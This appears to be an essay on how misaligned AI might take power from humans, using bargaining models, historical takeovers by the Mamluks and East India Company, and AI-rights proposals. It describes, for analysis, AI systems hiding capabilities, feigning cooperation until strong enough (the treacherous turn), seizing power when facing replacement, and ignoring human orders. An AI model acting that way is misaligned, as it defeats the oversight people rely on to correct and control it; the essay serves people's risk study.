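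In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. An AI system that had taken over the world would have a similar problem if people could still build a rival to it. It would have to watch them for as long as they had the means, and might find it easier to take away their computers and factories, or to kill them.

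### Why a declining side may fight

Suppose two sides are evenly matched, and the prize and costs are the same as before. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now. But both know that one side's chance of winning will fall to 5 per cent next year, and they won't divide the prize until then. The rising side could then expect 95 − 10 = 85 from war, so it would leave the other at most 15. The declining side can expect 40 from fighting now and at most 15 from waiting, so it fights.

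The rising side also expects only 40 from this war and would like to avoid it. It could promise to take 55 next year and leave 45, which would be better for both sides. But next year it could get 85 by fighting, so it will have no reason to keep the promise. The declining side therefore has to fight now unless the rising side can bind itself to its promise.

In this example both sides know everything about each other, and neither has to be especially greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. He thinks this partly explains why German leaders took such risks in 1914, when Russia was growing stronger, though he doubts it would have caused the war by itself.

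When Spain's native allies in Mexico made the treaties that Spain later broke, they were the side whose relative power would decline, though they may not have foreseen how quickly epidemics and new arrivals from Spain would shift the balance of power.

A rising side can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own strength. In the example, if the declining side's chance of winning never fell below 30 per cent, a later deal could still leave it 40, and it would gain nothing by fighting now. The balance can therefore shift by 20 points, the same as the total a war would waste, without causing a war. Powell shows more generally that shifts in power lead to war when they are large and fast compared with what the two sides save by not fighting.

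Humans would be the declining side if AI systems kept improving. People could act early without going to war, by stopping the training of more capable systems or limiting the chips available to AI. But a system that expected people to do this would have a reason to hide its abilities.

### Losing everything without a war

Some concessions weaken the side that makes them. In 149 BC Rome demanded that Carthage hand over 300 children of leading families as hostages, and then the city's weapons. Carthage did both. The Roman consuls then told the Carthaginians to leave their city and settle at least ten miles from the sea. The Carthaginians refused, made new weapons and held out for three years before the Romans destroyed the city and sold the survivors into slavery.

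Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that a weaker side that sees subjugation coming may still not fight if each demand is small enough. Each year the stronger side demands as much as it can without making war the better choice for the weaker side. The weaker side keeps the rest for another year but enters the next round of bargaining with less land and a smaller chance of winning a war.

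Suppose the land yields 100 a year, and the stronger side starts with 60 of it. The odds in a war depend on the squares of the two holdings, so 60 against 40 gives odds of 36 to 16. A war would cost the weaker side 100, and each side values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. Fearon's model then gives these results:

| Years of bargaining | Weaker side's holding | Its chance of winning a war |
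|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 31% |
| 5 | 33 | 20% |
| 10 | 22 | 8% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% |

The first concession is only about 1 unit, and the two sides never fight. The weaker side still loses everything because each piece of land adds so much to its owner's strength. If land added less to military strength, the demands would stop at a division both sides could accept.

A war can still break out if a single concession suddenly shifts the balance of power, as the surrender of a mountain pass might. Powell found that in a more realistic version of the model, this happens only if the shift is fairly large compared with the losses from fighting. People who wanted to resist a stronger power would therefore need to recognise which demands were dangerous before granting them. That would be harder with AI systems than with mountain passes, because nobody can see on a map how much power a system gains from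 running a bank or a power grid.

### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that the two main obstacles to a deal, bad information and promises that nobody can enforce, are especially likely between humans and AI. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can plan around what people will do, and have roughly as much power as humanity. He leaves out far stronger systems because they wouldn't bargain with humans, just as people don't bargain with ants. Such systems would be at or below the bottom row of the table of possible deals.

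Two sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance, each demands at least 70 out of 100, and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein gives many reasons to expect this disagreement. Scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into chances of winning a war, and nobody has fought a war like this before. People also can't read a system's plans from its software. He thinks many people would be overconfident because they expect AI to remain a docile tool, and some would refuse to believe there was anyone to bargain with.

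The two sides can't always correct these mistakes by talking. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan knew more about both armies, but Fearon points out that Russia would not have believed its claims, and that revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work. An AI system that could shut down a country's power grid would face the same difficulty, because engineers might fix the grid's weakness as soon as the system demonstrated it. Baliga and Sjöström describe a more general result, that no method of negotiation can guarantee peace when each side's military strength is secret, because a weak side could always gain by claiming to be strong.

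Goldstein's second worry is that AI may improve quickly and in sudden jumps, particularly if AI systems help design their successors. People could not then trust a deal made while the two sides were equal. Some of the most likely disputes would also be about power. A system might want the right to improve itself, while people might want an off switch, and whichever side gave way would be weaker in every later dispute.

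He also fears that a war between humans and AI would be harder to limit than one between countries. Enemies often spare each other's cities or avoid certain weapons because each expects the other to do the same. An AI system may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities.

Goldstein proposes several remedies. Researchers could improve information by developing better tests of AI ability, studying how systems reach their decisions, and running war games. Governments could prevent sudden shifts in power by capping how fast AI improves and forbidding systems to improve themselves. He suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. People could also adopt an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and publish a list that matched each human city with a group of computers they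 would destroy if the city were destroyed. Trade and a share in democratic government might give AI systems more to lose from a war.

The cap is the most promising of these remedies because it deals directly with the problem in the worked example. However, rival companies and countries would have to agree to it, and they have a commitment problem of their own. Better information could prevent a war from starting by mistake, but it wouldn't improve the terms for a side that was certain to lose. Giving AI systems territory or votes might make peace more attractive to them, but it would also give them more power in the next round of bargaining.

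### Trade and compromise within the law

Matthew Barnett, who argued with Kokotajlo about smallpox, expects AI systems to work within human institutions even if they don't share human goals. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a series of short online posts, he doubts any one system will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He thinks misaligned systems are more likely to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and use their wages to get what they want.

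Barnett imagines an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it has no rights, owners who discover this goal can shut it down or change the goal, so it has good reason to lie and perhaps to rebel. If it can own property, it can buy a factory, and breaking the law would then risk losing the factory and all the paperclips it might produce. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that such systems could negotiate openly with people instead of pretending to share their aims.

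The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people should care more about sharing laws with future robots than about sharing values with them. If robots relied on the same property rights to keep the peace among themselves, they would have a reason to respect human property, because robbing people might weaken a system the robots themselves needed.

Barnett and Hanson are right that agents with very different aims can live together under shared laws, as people who dislike one another do in any large city. Their argument is strongest when there are many AI systems and none can defeat the others, and weaker if the systems can act together or one is far ahead.

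People could also lose most of their influence without anyone breaking the law. Suppose AI systems start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 3 per cent. After about thirty years they would own half of all wealth, and property law would protect their half too. Barnett finds such a future less alarming than many people do. He predicts peaceful coexistence and argues that what happens to the AIs themselves also matters.

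### Rights for AI systems

Law professor Peter Salib and the same Simon Goldstein turn this idea into a legal proposal in the *Virginia Law Review* (2026). They argue that if AI systems have no rights, humans and AI systems will each do best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. They base their case on human safety, not on whether AI systems can suffer.

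The rights would allow the two sides to make many small deals that each require little trust. For example, an AI system could work for a month for a month's pay. If the customer refused to pay, the system could sue and stop working, and it would have lost only a month's work. Each deal that went well would make the relationship more valuable to both sides.

Suppose an AI system could gain 80 by seizing people's property, after subtracting its losses from the fight, or 5 a year by trading with them. Ignoring interest, trade is better if the system expects it to last more than 16 years. But if the system learns to do almost everything that people do for it, trade may be worth only 0.5 a year, and it would take 160 years to match the gain from theft. The proposal therefore works best while AI still needs people, which fits Grace's point about useful niches. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that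 these rights would solve every problem.

Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each prefer to shoot the other in the back but would both choose peace over a fair fight. Repeated dealings can't make them trust each other, because whoever is shot can't punish the other for breaking the agreement. Trade helps only if it makes each of them want the other alive. An AI system that gained a little from trade but thought people might one day switch it off might still prefer to attack first.

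Companies might resist the proposal simply because an AI system that owned its wages could keep the money its developer had hoped to earn from its work. This concern came up in a 2025 interview with Salib on episode 44 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. The developer might recover its costs by taking a share of the wages, but a large share would give the system less reason to cooperate.

### Who would enforce the law

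The most serious objection to these proposals is that law protects the weak only while someone strong benefits from upholding it. A law is a kind of promise, so Powell's argument about promises applies to it. People could grant AI systems rights today and enforce those rights through human courts and police. But people would need the same laws to protect humans later, when AI systems might be far stronger and might control enforcement.

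The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, a written constitution, prosperous farms and a newspaper when prospectors found gold on their land in the late 1820s. Georgia claimed the land and began giving it to white settlers by lottery. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but neither the state nor President Andrew Jackson acted on the ruling. Soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 people died as a result.

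This case is particularly hard to reconcile with Hanson's argument. Georgia's settlers relied on property rights among themselves, and they kept respecting one another's property after taking Cherokee farms. They could do this without fearing that their own farms would be taken next, because everyone knew who counted as Cherokee. AI systems could distinguish themselves from humans at least as easily.

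Hanson's argument would be stronger if AI systems differed greatly in ability. An older system might worry that newer, more capable ones would take its property after taking people's. It would then have a reason to defend everyone's rights, as would any other system that expected to fall behind. These systems could protect people only if together they were strong enough to restrain the most capable systems, and if those systems couldn't win their support by promising to leave them alone.

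## The Mamluks and the East India Company as takeovers from within

Cortés invaded Mexico, but the Mamluks and the East India Company took over from within, after rulers had handed them an army or taxes. In Egypt in 1250, the Mamluks, soldiers who had once been slaves, killed the sultan they were supposed to guard, and their commanders soon ruled in his place. In India, the Company started with a few warehouses that local rulers had let it open, and by 1818 it dominated most of the subcontinent. In both cases, rulers gave away power because the recipients were useful. People are now giving AI systems work, money and access to computers for the same reason, so these cases may be better precedents for AI than invasions are.

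### Soldiers bought for their loyalty

The Arabic word *mamluk* means "owned". Many medieval Muslim rulers distrusted their relatives and tribal allies, who had followers of their own, so they bought boys from outside the Muslim world and trained them as soldiers. Most of those sold in thirteenth-century Egypt were Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. They had no family in Cairo to favour. They lived in barracks, became Muslims and trained for years as mounted archers before their master freed them. The best became amirs, or commanders, and received an *iqta*, the right to collect taxes from a piece of land. In *The Mamluk Sultanate*, Petry quotes a medieval account of how government buyers bid more for recruits than they were worth to strengthen the recruits' loyalty.

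In principle, no mamluk could found a powerful family. His sons could not join the corps because they were born free Muslims, whom nobody could lawfully enslave. His iqta also went back to the ruler when he died, though this rule may have been weak in practice. Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*, cites a fourteenth-century chronicler who wrote that a dead mamluk's iqta passed to his son, or to a comrade if he had no son.

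Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt from 1240 to 1249, belonged to Saladin's family, the Ayyubids. His relatives held the cities of Syria and often fought him and one another. He bought many Turkish mamluks and formed some of them into a regiment, the Bahriyya, which historians usually put at 800 to 1,000 men. Later chroniclers claimed that mamluks made up most of his army. Lev considers this claim untenable and describes the Bahriyya as a small corps that lacked cohesion.

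### The killing of Turanshah

Louis IX of France invaded Egypt in June 1249, and al-Salih died in camp that November while the French were advancing on Cairo. His widow Shajar al-Durr, the general Fakhr al-Din and a court eunuch hid his death and issued orders in his name. They also sent for his son Turanshah, who lived in what is now south-eastern Turkey.

The sultan's deputy in Cairo, Husam al-Din, soon saw through the deception. According to *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (El-Merheb, 2024), he noticed that new orders reversed the sultan's decisions, and he traced the forged signature to a servant's handwriting. But he thought the danger came from a familiar kind of usurper. Fakhr al-Din, a free man from a distinguished family, was rumoured to want to rule through a young Ayyubid prince, so Husam al-Din locked up the prince and urged Turanshah to hurry.

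Fakhr al-Din died fighting the French in February 1250, just before Turanshah reached the army. In April the Egyptians destroyed the French force and captured Louis, and the mamluks played a large part in the victory. Turanshah then gave the best posts to men he had brought with him. He dismissed Husam al-Din and broke a promise to give Alexandria to Aqtay, the leader of the Bahriyya. One chronicler reports that Turanshah, when drunk, sliced the tops off candles with his sword and said he would do the same to the Bahriyya.

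Turanshah was about to make peace with Louis, which would have left him free to purge his father's men. They attacked first, after a banquet on 2 May (Lev gives 3 May). The first blow only wounded him. He shouted that the Bahriyya had done it, and after that they were afraid to stop. He fled into a wooden tower and again offered Aqtay Alexandria, but Aqtay didn't believe him. The mamluks killed him on the bank of the Nile.

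Like Fearon's declining side, the mamluks had an advantage that week but expected to lose it. An AI system that learned its owners planned to replace it would be in a similar position, if it cared about surviving or about goals its replacement might not share.

Others also helped the mamluks, or at least let them act. El-Merheb draws on a chronicle that describes twenty-three conspirators, including members of the old sultan's entourage who did not belong to the Bahriyya. Sergeants of another elite corps told their men that the attack was for the best. Husam al-Din had cavalry nearby but did nothing. The killers and the old sultan's officers agreed so quickly on how to share power that El-Merheb suspects they had planned the coup together.

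The mamluks made Shajar al-Durr sultan, perhaps because she had been al-Salih's wife and knew how he had governed. According to Levanoni's *Shajar al-Durr*, she was one of only three women who held formal power in medieval Islam. She ruled for about three months, then had to marry the mamluk commander Aybak, who became sultan. To reassure people loyal to the old dynasty, Aybak shared the title with a six-year-old Ayyubid boy. Both names appeared on official documents for a while, but Aybak later imprisoned the boy.

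### The comparison with AI

An essay on an AI forum compares the Mamluks to misaligned AI. According to the essay, the Ayyubids designed a long training programme to produce capable, obedient servants, came to depend on them, and lost power when those servants faced the equivalent of being switched off. The Mamluks then took control of their own recruitment, which the essay likens to AI systems copying themselves without human help. It adds, half in jest, that Egypt was better off. The Mamluks defeated the Mongols in 1260, expelled the crusaders and made Cairo one of the richest cities in the medieval world.

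The comparison works best for recruitment. Sultans and amirs kept buying, training and freeing boys until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, so the regime renewed itself for 267 years without relying on Egyptians for soldiers. But its recruits had to come from abroad. Many came by ship from the Black Sea past Constantinople, and sultans made treaties with the Byzantine emperor to keep the route open. A blockade could have done the Mamluks great harm, as a chip shortage could to AI systems trying to multiply.

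The Mamluks also succeeded, according to the essay, partly because they stuck together. They were united when they killed Turanshah in 1250, but not in the years that followed. In 1254 Aybak had Aqtay murdered, and most of the Bahriyya fled to Syria, where they served one Ayyubid prince after another. Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed in 1257 and was killed for it. Qutuz, one of Aybak's mamluks, took the throne in 1259. The next year Baybars, one of Turanshah's attackers, conspired to kill Qutuz and replaced him. The Ayyubids still failed to recover Egypt. When their army invaded from Syria early in 1251, some of its slave soldiers changed sides during the battle. Servants can therefore overthrow their masters without being united, if the masters are divided too.

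The Mamluks also remained interested in founding dynasties. *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate* (Levanoni 2009) describes them as ambiguous about how the throne should pass on. Descendants of the sultan Qalawun, who took power in 1279, reigned for most of the following century. *The mamlūks in Egypt and Syria* (2010) treats Barquq's seizure of power in 1382 as the return of a sultanate without a ruling dynasty.

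It is also doubtful that the training failed. After the victory of 1251, the Mamluks led a captured old enemy of al-Salih past the sultan's tomb and shouted to their dead master to look. They may have been as loyal to al-Salih as he had wished, but not to his son. A company could make the same mistake by training an AI system that serves one chief executive faithfully but treats the next as an intruder. Even the loyalty to al-Salih had limits, though, since most of his earlier mamluks had deserted him when he lost Damascus, before he ruled Egypt.

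The good outcome in the essay depended on what the Mamluks wanted. Like other powerful men of their time, they wanted wealth, honour, good marriages and a place in paradise, and they lived on taxes from Egyptian farms. So they needed peasants to work the land, scholars to declare their rule lawful and clerks to keep the accounts. Lev mentions one official whose main assets were his loyalty and his ability to speak Turkish with the amirs.

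For most Egyptians, the takeover replaced one set of unchosen rulers with another. Aybak frightened the population into paying new taxes, and in 1253 Arab tribes rebelled, partly because they refused to be ruled by former slaves. The tribes lost, but their revolt shows that the Mamluks had not totally subjugated the people they taxed. The Mamluks took power from a dynasty, and the rest of the population kept about as much influence over its rulers as before. An AI system might not need a population's taxes, and it might not want any of the things that made the Mamluks tolerable as rulers.

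### A trading company with an army

The East India Company, which Queen Elizabeth I chartered in 1600, was a London business with shareholders. Indian rulers let it open trading posts because it paid for cloth and spices in silver. The Company leased or was given most of its early ports, whereas Albuquerque had seized his. In 1686 it attacked the Mughal empire, then the strongest state in India, and lost badly. The emperor Aurangzeb made it apologise and pay a fine, but let it go on trading because the trade was worth having.

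The Company acquired its power over Bengal and Hyderabad through a series of bargains, each with something in it for someone in India.

| Year | What the Company gained | What its Indian partners gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1639 | A site for a fort at Madras | The local ruler hoped for more trade and customs revenue |
| 1717 | Duty-free trade in Bengal | The emperor received 3,000 rupees a year |
| 1757 | A friendly ruler in Bengal, money and land | Mir Jafar became ruler, and bankers got rid of an enemy |
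| 1765 | The right to collect Bengal's taxes | The emperor received 2.6 million rupees a year |
| 1798 | Control of Hyderabad's foreign policy | Hyderabad's ruler received protection from his neighbours |

The first two bargains did little harm by themselves. But in the 1740s the British and French companies went to war in southern India and trained Indian infantrymen, known as sepoys, to fight in the European manner. In 1746 a few hundred French and Indian soldiers beat an army of about 10,000 near Madras. Seeing this, Indian princes with disputed thrones began to hire the companies' troops.

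In Bengal the Company strengthened its fort at Calcutta without permission and let others misuse its duty-free passes. The ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked Calcutta in June 1756 and took it within days. But the Company could ship soldiers from its base at Madras, and Robert Clive recaptured the city the following January. Siraj had also alienated his general, Mir Jafar, and the Jagat Seths, the banking family that financed his government. They plotted with Clive to replace him. At Plassey on 23 June 1757 Clive had about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them sepoys, against some 50,000. Mir Jafar commanded a large part of Siraj's army and kept it out of the fighting.

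Historians disagree about who led the plot. Some emphasise the quarrels at Siraj's court, while Sushil Chaudhury argued in *The Prelude to Empire* (2000) that the British led it. In either case, the Company could not have won so easily without people Siraj had trusted with his money and his army.

Mir Jafar promised the Company 10 million rupees and made large gifts to its officers. Clive alone received about £234,000. When Mir Jafar could not keep up the payments, the Company replaced him with Mir Qasim, who understood the danger. Mir Qasim moved his capital away from Calcutta, built a modern army and in 1763 abolished internal customs duties for everybody, so the Company's traders lost their advantage. The Company went to war with him, and at Buxar in 1764 about 7,000 of its troops defeated a much larger army that he had assembled with the emperor and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh.

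In August 1765 the emperor, Shah Alam, gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive forecast in a letter to the directors that revenue would be 25 million rupees a year. Government and the army would cost 6 million, the ruler of Bengal would get 4.2 million and the emperor 2.6 million, leaving the Company 12.2 million, or about £1.65 million. The emperor was selling the taxes of his richest provinces for about a tenth of their value, but this was more than he had been getting, because he had lost control of Bengal years before.

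By 1772 the Company had cut the allowance of Bengal's ruler to 1.6 million, and it soon stopped paying the emperor. Neither man could make the Company keep its promises once it had the revenue and the army.

Wars and corruption consumed Clive's profits, but Bengal's taxes paid for soldiers. By commonly cited estimates, the Company had about 3,000 regular troops in 1750, 26,000 in 1763, 67,000 in 1778 and more than 150,000 by 1805, most of them Indian. It offered sepoys regular pay, which many Indian rulers could not. William Dalrymple stresses in *The Anarchy* (2019) that Indian bankers lent to the Company because it repaid them reliably. Their loans allowed it to outlast opponents who fought just as well.

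The Company also rented out its army. Under what the British called a subsidiary alliance, a ruler paid for Company troops to protect him and gave up his own foreign policy. If he fell behind, the Company took land, which left him with less income for the next payment. In 1801 the ruler of Awadh handed over about half his territory in this way. Each concession helped pay for the army that could demand another, much as in Fearon's model, where a weaker side loses everything without a war. The Company killed Tipu Sultan of Mysore in 1799, with help from Hyderabad. In 1818 it broke the power of the Marathas, its last great rivals outside the north-west.

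The people of Bengal did worse under their new rulers than most Egyptians had under theirs. A famine in 1769–70 killed at least a million, and perhaps several times that. The Company needed living peasants as much as the Mamluks did, but it kept tax collection close to its usual level throughout the famine. Its shareholders were far away, and many of its officials hoped to make a fortune and go home. Rulers' need for taxpayers does little to protect those taxpayers when the rulers don't expect to stay.

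Still, the Company always depended on Indians. In 1857 most of its Bengal army mutinied, and the Company came close to losing northern India. It kept control with reinforcements from Britain and with other Indian soldiers, especially from the Punjab.

The East India Company also answered to the British state. Parliament supervised it more and more closely from 1773, and in 1858 took away its power to govern. The Company had been a useful servant in India and had escaped control there, but the state that chartered it could still restrain it. This did not free Indians, because the British government then ruled India itself.

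### When rulers could still have turned back

Both takeovers came after plenty of warning. In 1230 the sultan al-Kamil heard that his son al-Salih had bought as many as 1,000 mamluks while governing Egypt in his absence. Al-Kamil arrested some of his son's men, tried to recover the money and chose another heir. This worked, but al-Kamil, who had mamluks of his own, objected only to his son having such soldiers.

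Ten years later, slave soldiers and eunuch officers overthrew al-Salih's brother and invited al-Salih to rule Egypt. He distrusted the conspirators, so he imprisoned them and gave their land to mamluks he had bought himself. Lev finds it hard to explain why al-Salih still relied on mamluks after a coup and the earlier desertions. The most likely reason is that his relatives had mamluks too, so disbanding his own would have left him vulnerable to his relatives, even though it would have reduced the danger from his guards.

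By 1250 Turanshah had much less freedom to act. He announced a purge of his father's officers before he had anyone to carry it out. He could have kept them in their posts and replaced them slowly, as later sultans tried to do with their predecessors' men.

Indian rulers could also see what the Company was doing. Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that it had behaved like a government since the seventeenth century, with its own courts, taxes and soldiers in the towns it held. It is therefore misleading to describe it as a harmless business that drifted into politics after Plassey. This suggests looking at which powers an AI system already has, whatever its stated purpose.

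Around 1780 the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad agreed to fight the Company together, and in September 1780 Mysore destroyed a Company army at Pollilur. The Company then bargained with its opponents separately. Hyderabad dropped out, and the Marathas made peace in 1782. By 1799 Hyderabad was helping the Company to destroy Mysore. Hyderabad's ruler had reason to fear Mysore and the Marathas, which were nearer than the Company and had attacked him before.

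In both countries, rulers kept strengthening a dangerous servant because they were more afraid of a rival. Companies and governments are in much the same position if they feel they can't slow down AI while others race ahead. Al-Kamil could disarm his son because he had more power than his son did, but after al-Kamil died, no Ayyubid had that authority over the whole family.

### Guards and companies that never took over

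People looking for precedents tend to remember the Mamluks of Egypt, who took power, and overlook the slave soldiers who remained guards all their lives. Linda Northrup's chapter *The Bahrī Mamlūk sultanate, 1250–1390* describes military slavery as a prominent feature of nearly all Islamic societies for a thousand years. Few of these soldiers founded a state, although former slave commanders also did so at Ghazni in Afghanistan and at Delhi.

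Many others had great influence without replacing the dynasty. The Ottoman janissaries, who began as a slave corps, killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 when they suspected he meant to replace them, but they put another member of his family on the throne. In 1826 Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries with artillery. He succeeded where Osman had failed partly because he had first built up a force of gunners who would obey him.

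One way to avoid relying on selected cases is to count every ruler. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney 2013) compares how long rulers lasted in western Europe and the Muslim world before 1500. European reigns grew longer from about the ninth century, while Muslim reigns did not. Blaydes and Chaney attribute much of the difference to Muslim rulers' use of slave armies. European kings relied instead on landowners, who could restrain them but also had an interest in stability. The two regions differed in many other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If Blaydes and Chaney are right, slave soldiers generally made rulers less secure, even though few of these soldiers took the throne themselves.

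Trading companies seldom conquered their hosts either. The Levant Company, another group of London merchants, traded in the Ottoman empire for more than two centuries and never ruled any of it. The Dutch East India Company killed or drove out most of the Bandanese in 1621, but in Japan it submitted to the shogun's government. From 1641 the government confined the company's traders to a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, watched them closely and made them travel to the capital to pay their respects. They accepted this for more than 150 years because the trade was profitable and they could not have won a war. Japan got books, medicines and news of the outside world from them. But the shogun had no rival at home who might have hired Dutch soldiers against him, and the Chinese merchants at Nagasaki could supply much of what the Dutch did.

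## How sudden or hidden takeover differs from gradual loss of power

Power can shift quickly or slowly, whether or not the losing side can see it happening. The Mamluks overthrew their sultan in a day, while the East India Company took about sixty years after Plassey to dominate most of India. Writers on AI often draw a similar contrast but combine speed with visibility, comparing a sudden takeover that nobody sees coming with a slow loss of power that everybody can watch.

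| | The losing side can see it | The losing side cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Napoleon's invasion of northern Italy, 1796 | The military coup in Chile, 1973 |
| Slow | The East India Company's conquests, 1757–1818 | Stalin's rise in the Soviet Communist Party, 1922–29 |

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) describes how Napoleon's 38,000 soldiers faced 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians, who knew he was attacking them. He got between their armies and forced Piedmont out of the war in a little over two weeks. Stalin needed seven years to defeat his rivals. In 1922 he became the party's general secretary, a job his colleagues considered clerical. It let him choose officials all over the country, and by the time his rivals understood how much power this gave him, those officials were helping to vote them out.

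*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains why both speed and visibility matter. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. To stay in control, people must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They can fail because their information is late or wrong, or because they have too little time to react. Similarly, a driver can hit a wall because of fog or because the car is going too fast. To be safe, the driver must be able to stop within the distance they can see.

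### Why rivals need time

States often form alliances against a power that threatens to dominate them, but this takes time. In 1805 Napoleon defeated Austria while Prussia was still deciding whether to fight. Prussia went to war the next year, and he destroyed most of its army within weeks, before the Russians could help. Russia, Prussia and Austria first fought him together in 1813, and they won.

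Alliances often fail even when states have time to form them. William Wohlforth and colleagues (2007) studied eight cases spanning more than two thousand years and found that one state regularly came to dominate the others for long periods.

Suppose a rising power has a strength of 10 and its rivals have a constant combined strength of 100. If the rising power doubles its strength every T months, its strength after t months is 10 × 2^(t/T), and it catches up after about 3.3 × T months. The rivals need time to detect the danger, then agree on a response and carry it out. They win if they do all this before the rising power catches up.

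| Doubling time | Detection time | Response time | Rising power's strength when its rivals are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | 17 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 80 |
| 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 113 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 12 months | 226 |
| 24 months | 72 months | 12 months | 113 |

If a rising power has a doubling time of six months, three extra months of concealment turn its opponents' narrow victory into a defeat. If its doubling time is two years, it has to stay unnoticed for more than five and a half years to win. A slow-growing power can therefore still win through concealment, but it has to stay hidden for much longer.

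The rivals also have to unite. If only half of them join, their strength is 50, and they lose to a power that has reached 80. If the rivals had agreed in advance what to do, and could respond in three months instead of twelve, they would face a strength of only 48, even if that power doubled its strength every four months. The example leaves out the possibility that the rivals copy whatever is making the other side stronger, which would give them more time.

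### Cooperating until it can win

An AI system could delay detection by behaving well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called this danger a treacherous turn. Suppose a system has goals its makers would not accept and understands that they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. While it is weak, its best plan is to cooperate. It passes their tests, so they trust it with more work and more computers. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it no longer has any reason to cooperate.

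If a dangerous system hides the danger perfectly, its makers learn nothing from its good behaviour. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous. If safe and dangerous systems both pass every test, the chance is still 10 per cent after a thousand tests. But if concealment is imperfect, so that a dangerous system would fail 1 test in 100 and a safe one would never fail, a clean record of 100 tests lowers the chance to about 4 per cent, and 500 tests lower it to less than 0.1 per cent. This second calculation assumes that the system cannot tell when it is being tested.

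Bostrom also described a treacherous turn that involves no lying. Suppose developers train a system to make its owner happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful. Once it is much more capable, it discovers that it can do better by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the owner's brain. Its goal has not changed and it never hid anything, so a test for dishonesty would not have found the problem.

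One reason for hope is that a system might be bad at deception before it became good at it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a related possibility. Developers improve systems through many small changes, so a system may already do roughly what they want before it is sophisticated enough to gain from secretly seeking influence. But he pointed out that if such a system still misunderstood its task slightly, a little more influence-seeking might improve its test results just as much as a better understanding would. He didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that some would appear by default.

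Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. Salvador Allende had won the presidency in 1970 with about 36 per cent of the vote, and his coalition won 44 per cent in the congressional elections of March 1973. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him. They ruled for about seventeen years, tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. Chin suggests that a capable AI system might one day organise a similar takeover remotely, with even fewer warning signs.

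The comparison works well for speed but less well for secrecy, because Chileans had been expecting a coup for months. In June a tank regiment had attacked the presidential palace. In August the army's commander resigned after losing the support of his generals, and Allende replaced him with Augusto Pinochet, whom he believed to be loyal. Nineteen days later Pinochet helped lead the coup. Allende saw the danger but relied on Pinochet to protect him from it. A company that used one AI system to watch another could make the same mistake if the system doing the watching were also disloyal.

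The coup did not make Pinochet's rule permanent either. In 1988 he held a referendum on whether he should stay in power, lost it, and left the presidency in 1990. He still needed Chileans to run the country, and foreign governments were watching the vote. An AI system that needed nobody would have less reason to hold a referendum or accept the result.

### Losing power without a decisive moment

Christiano expected trouble to start with a society that got better and better at whatever it could measure, and thought the familiar picture of a powerful AI system taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong. For example, it is much easier to measure whether an AI system persuaded Bob to vote for Alice than whether it helped him work out if he should. Machine learning can try a vast number of persuasion strategies and keep the ones that measurably work, so Christiano expected persuasion to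 improve much faster than honest advice.

The same would happen elsewhere. If a city judges its police by the number of reported crimes, the police can improve their figures by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies and spend their returns trying to change the world, while AI advisers convinced them that their efforts were working.

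People would correct such failures for a while by choosing better measures. But as the economy became more complicated, they would need AI to do this too, and its work would also depend on what could be measured. Many people would vaguely sense that something was wrong. Experts would disagree, partly because people really were getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues also expect this growing wealth to mask the loss of influence. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Most people might never agree that society had gone off course.

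Christiano's story is slow and only partly visible at first, but then it moves fast. Some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake, and at first they would get it by being useful and looking harmless. People would catch a few of them misbehaving and fix the problem. Eventually society would depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, and the systems seeking influence would no longer gain anything by behaving well.

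Christiano also described a version with no visible disaster. A general gives an order to an automated army, and the army ignores it. The government panics and tries to respond, but it has to use other automated institutions, which ignore it too. The general's title and legal powers would be unchanged. Nobody could say precisely when he had lost control of the army, because he had never before given an order that it had reason to refuse.

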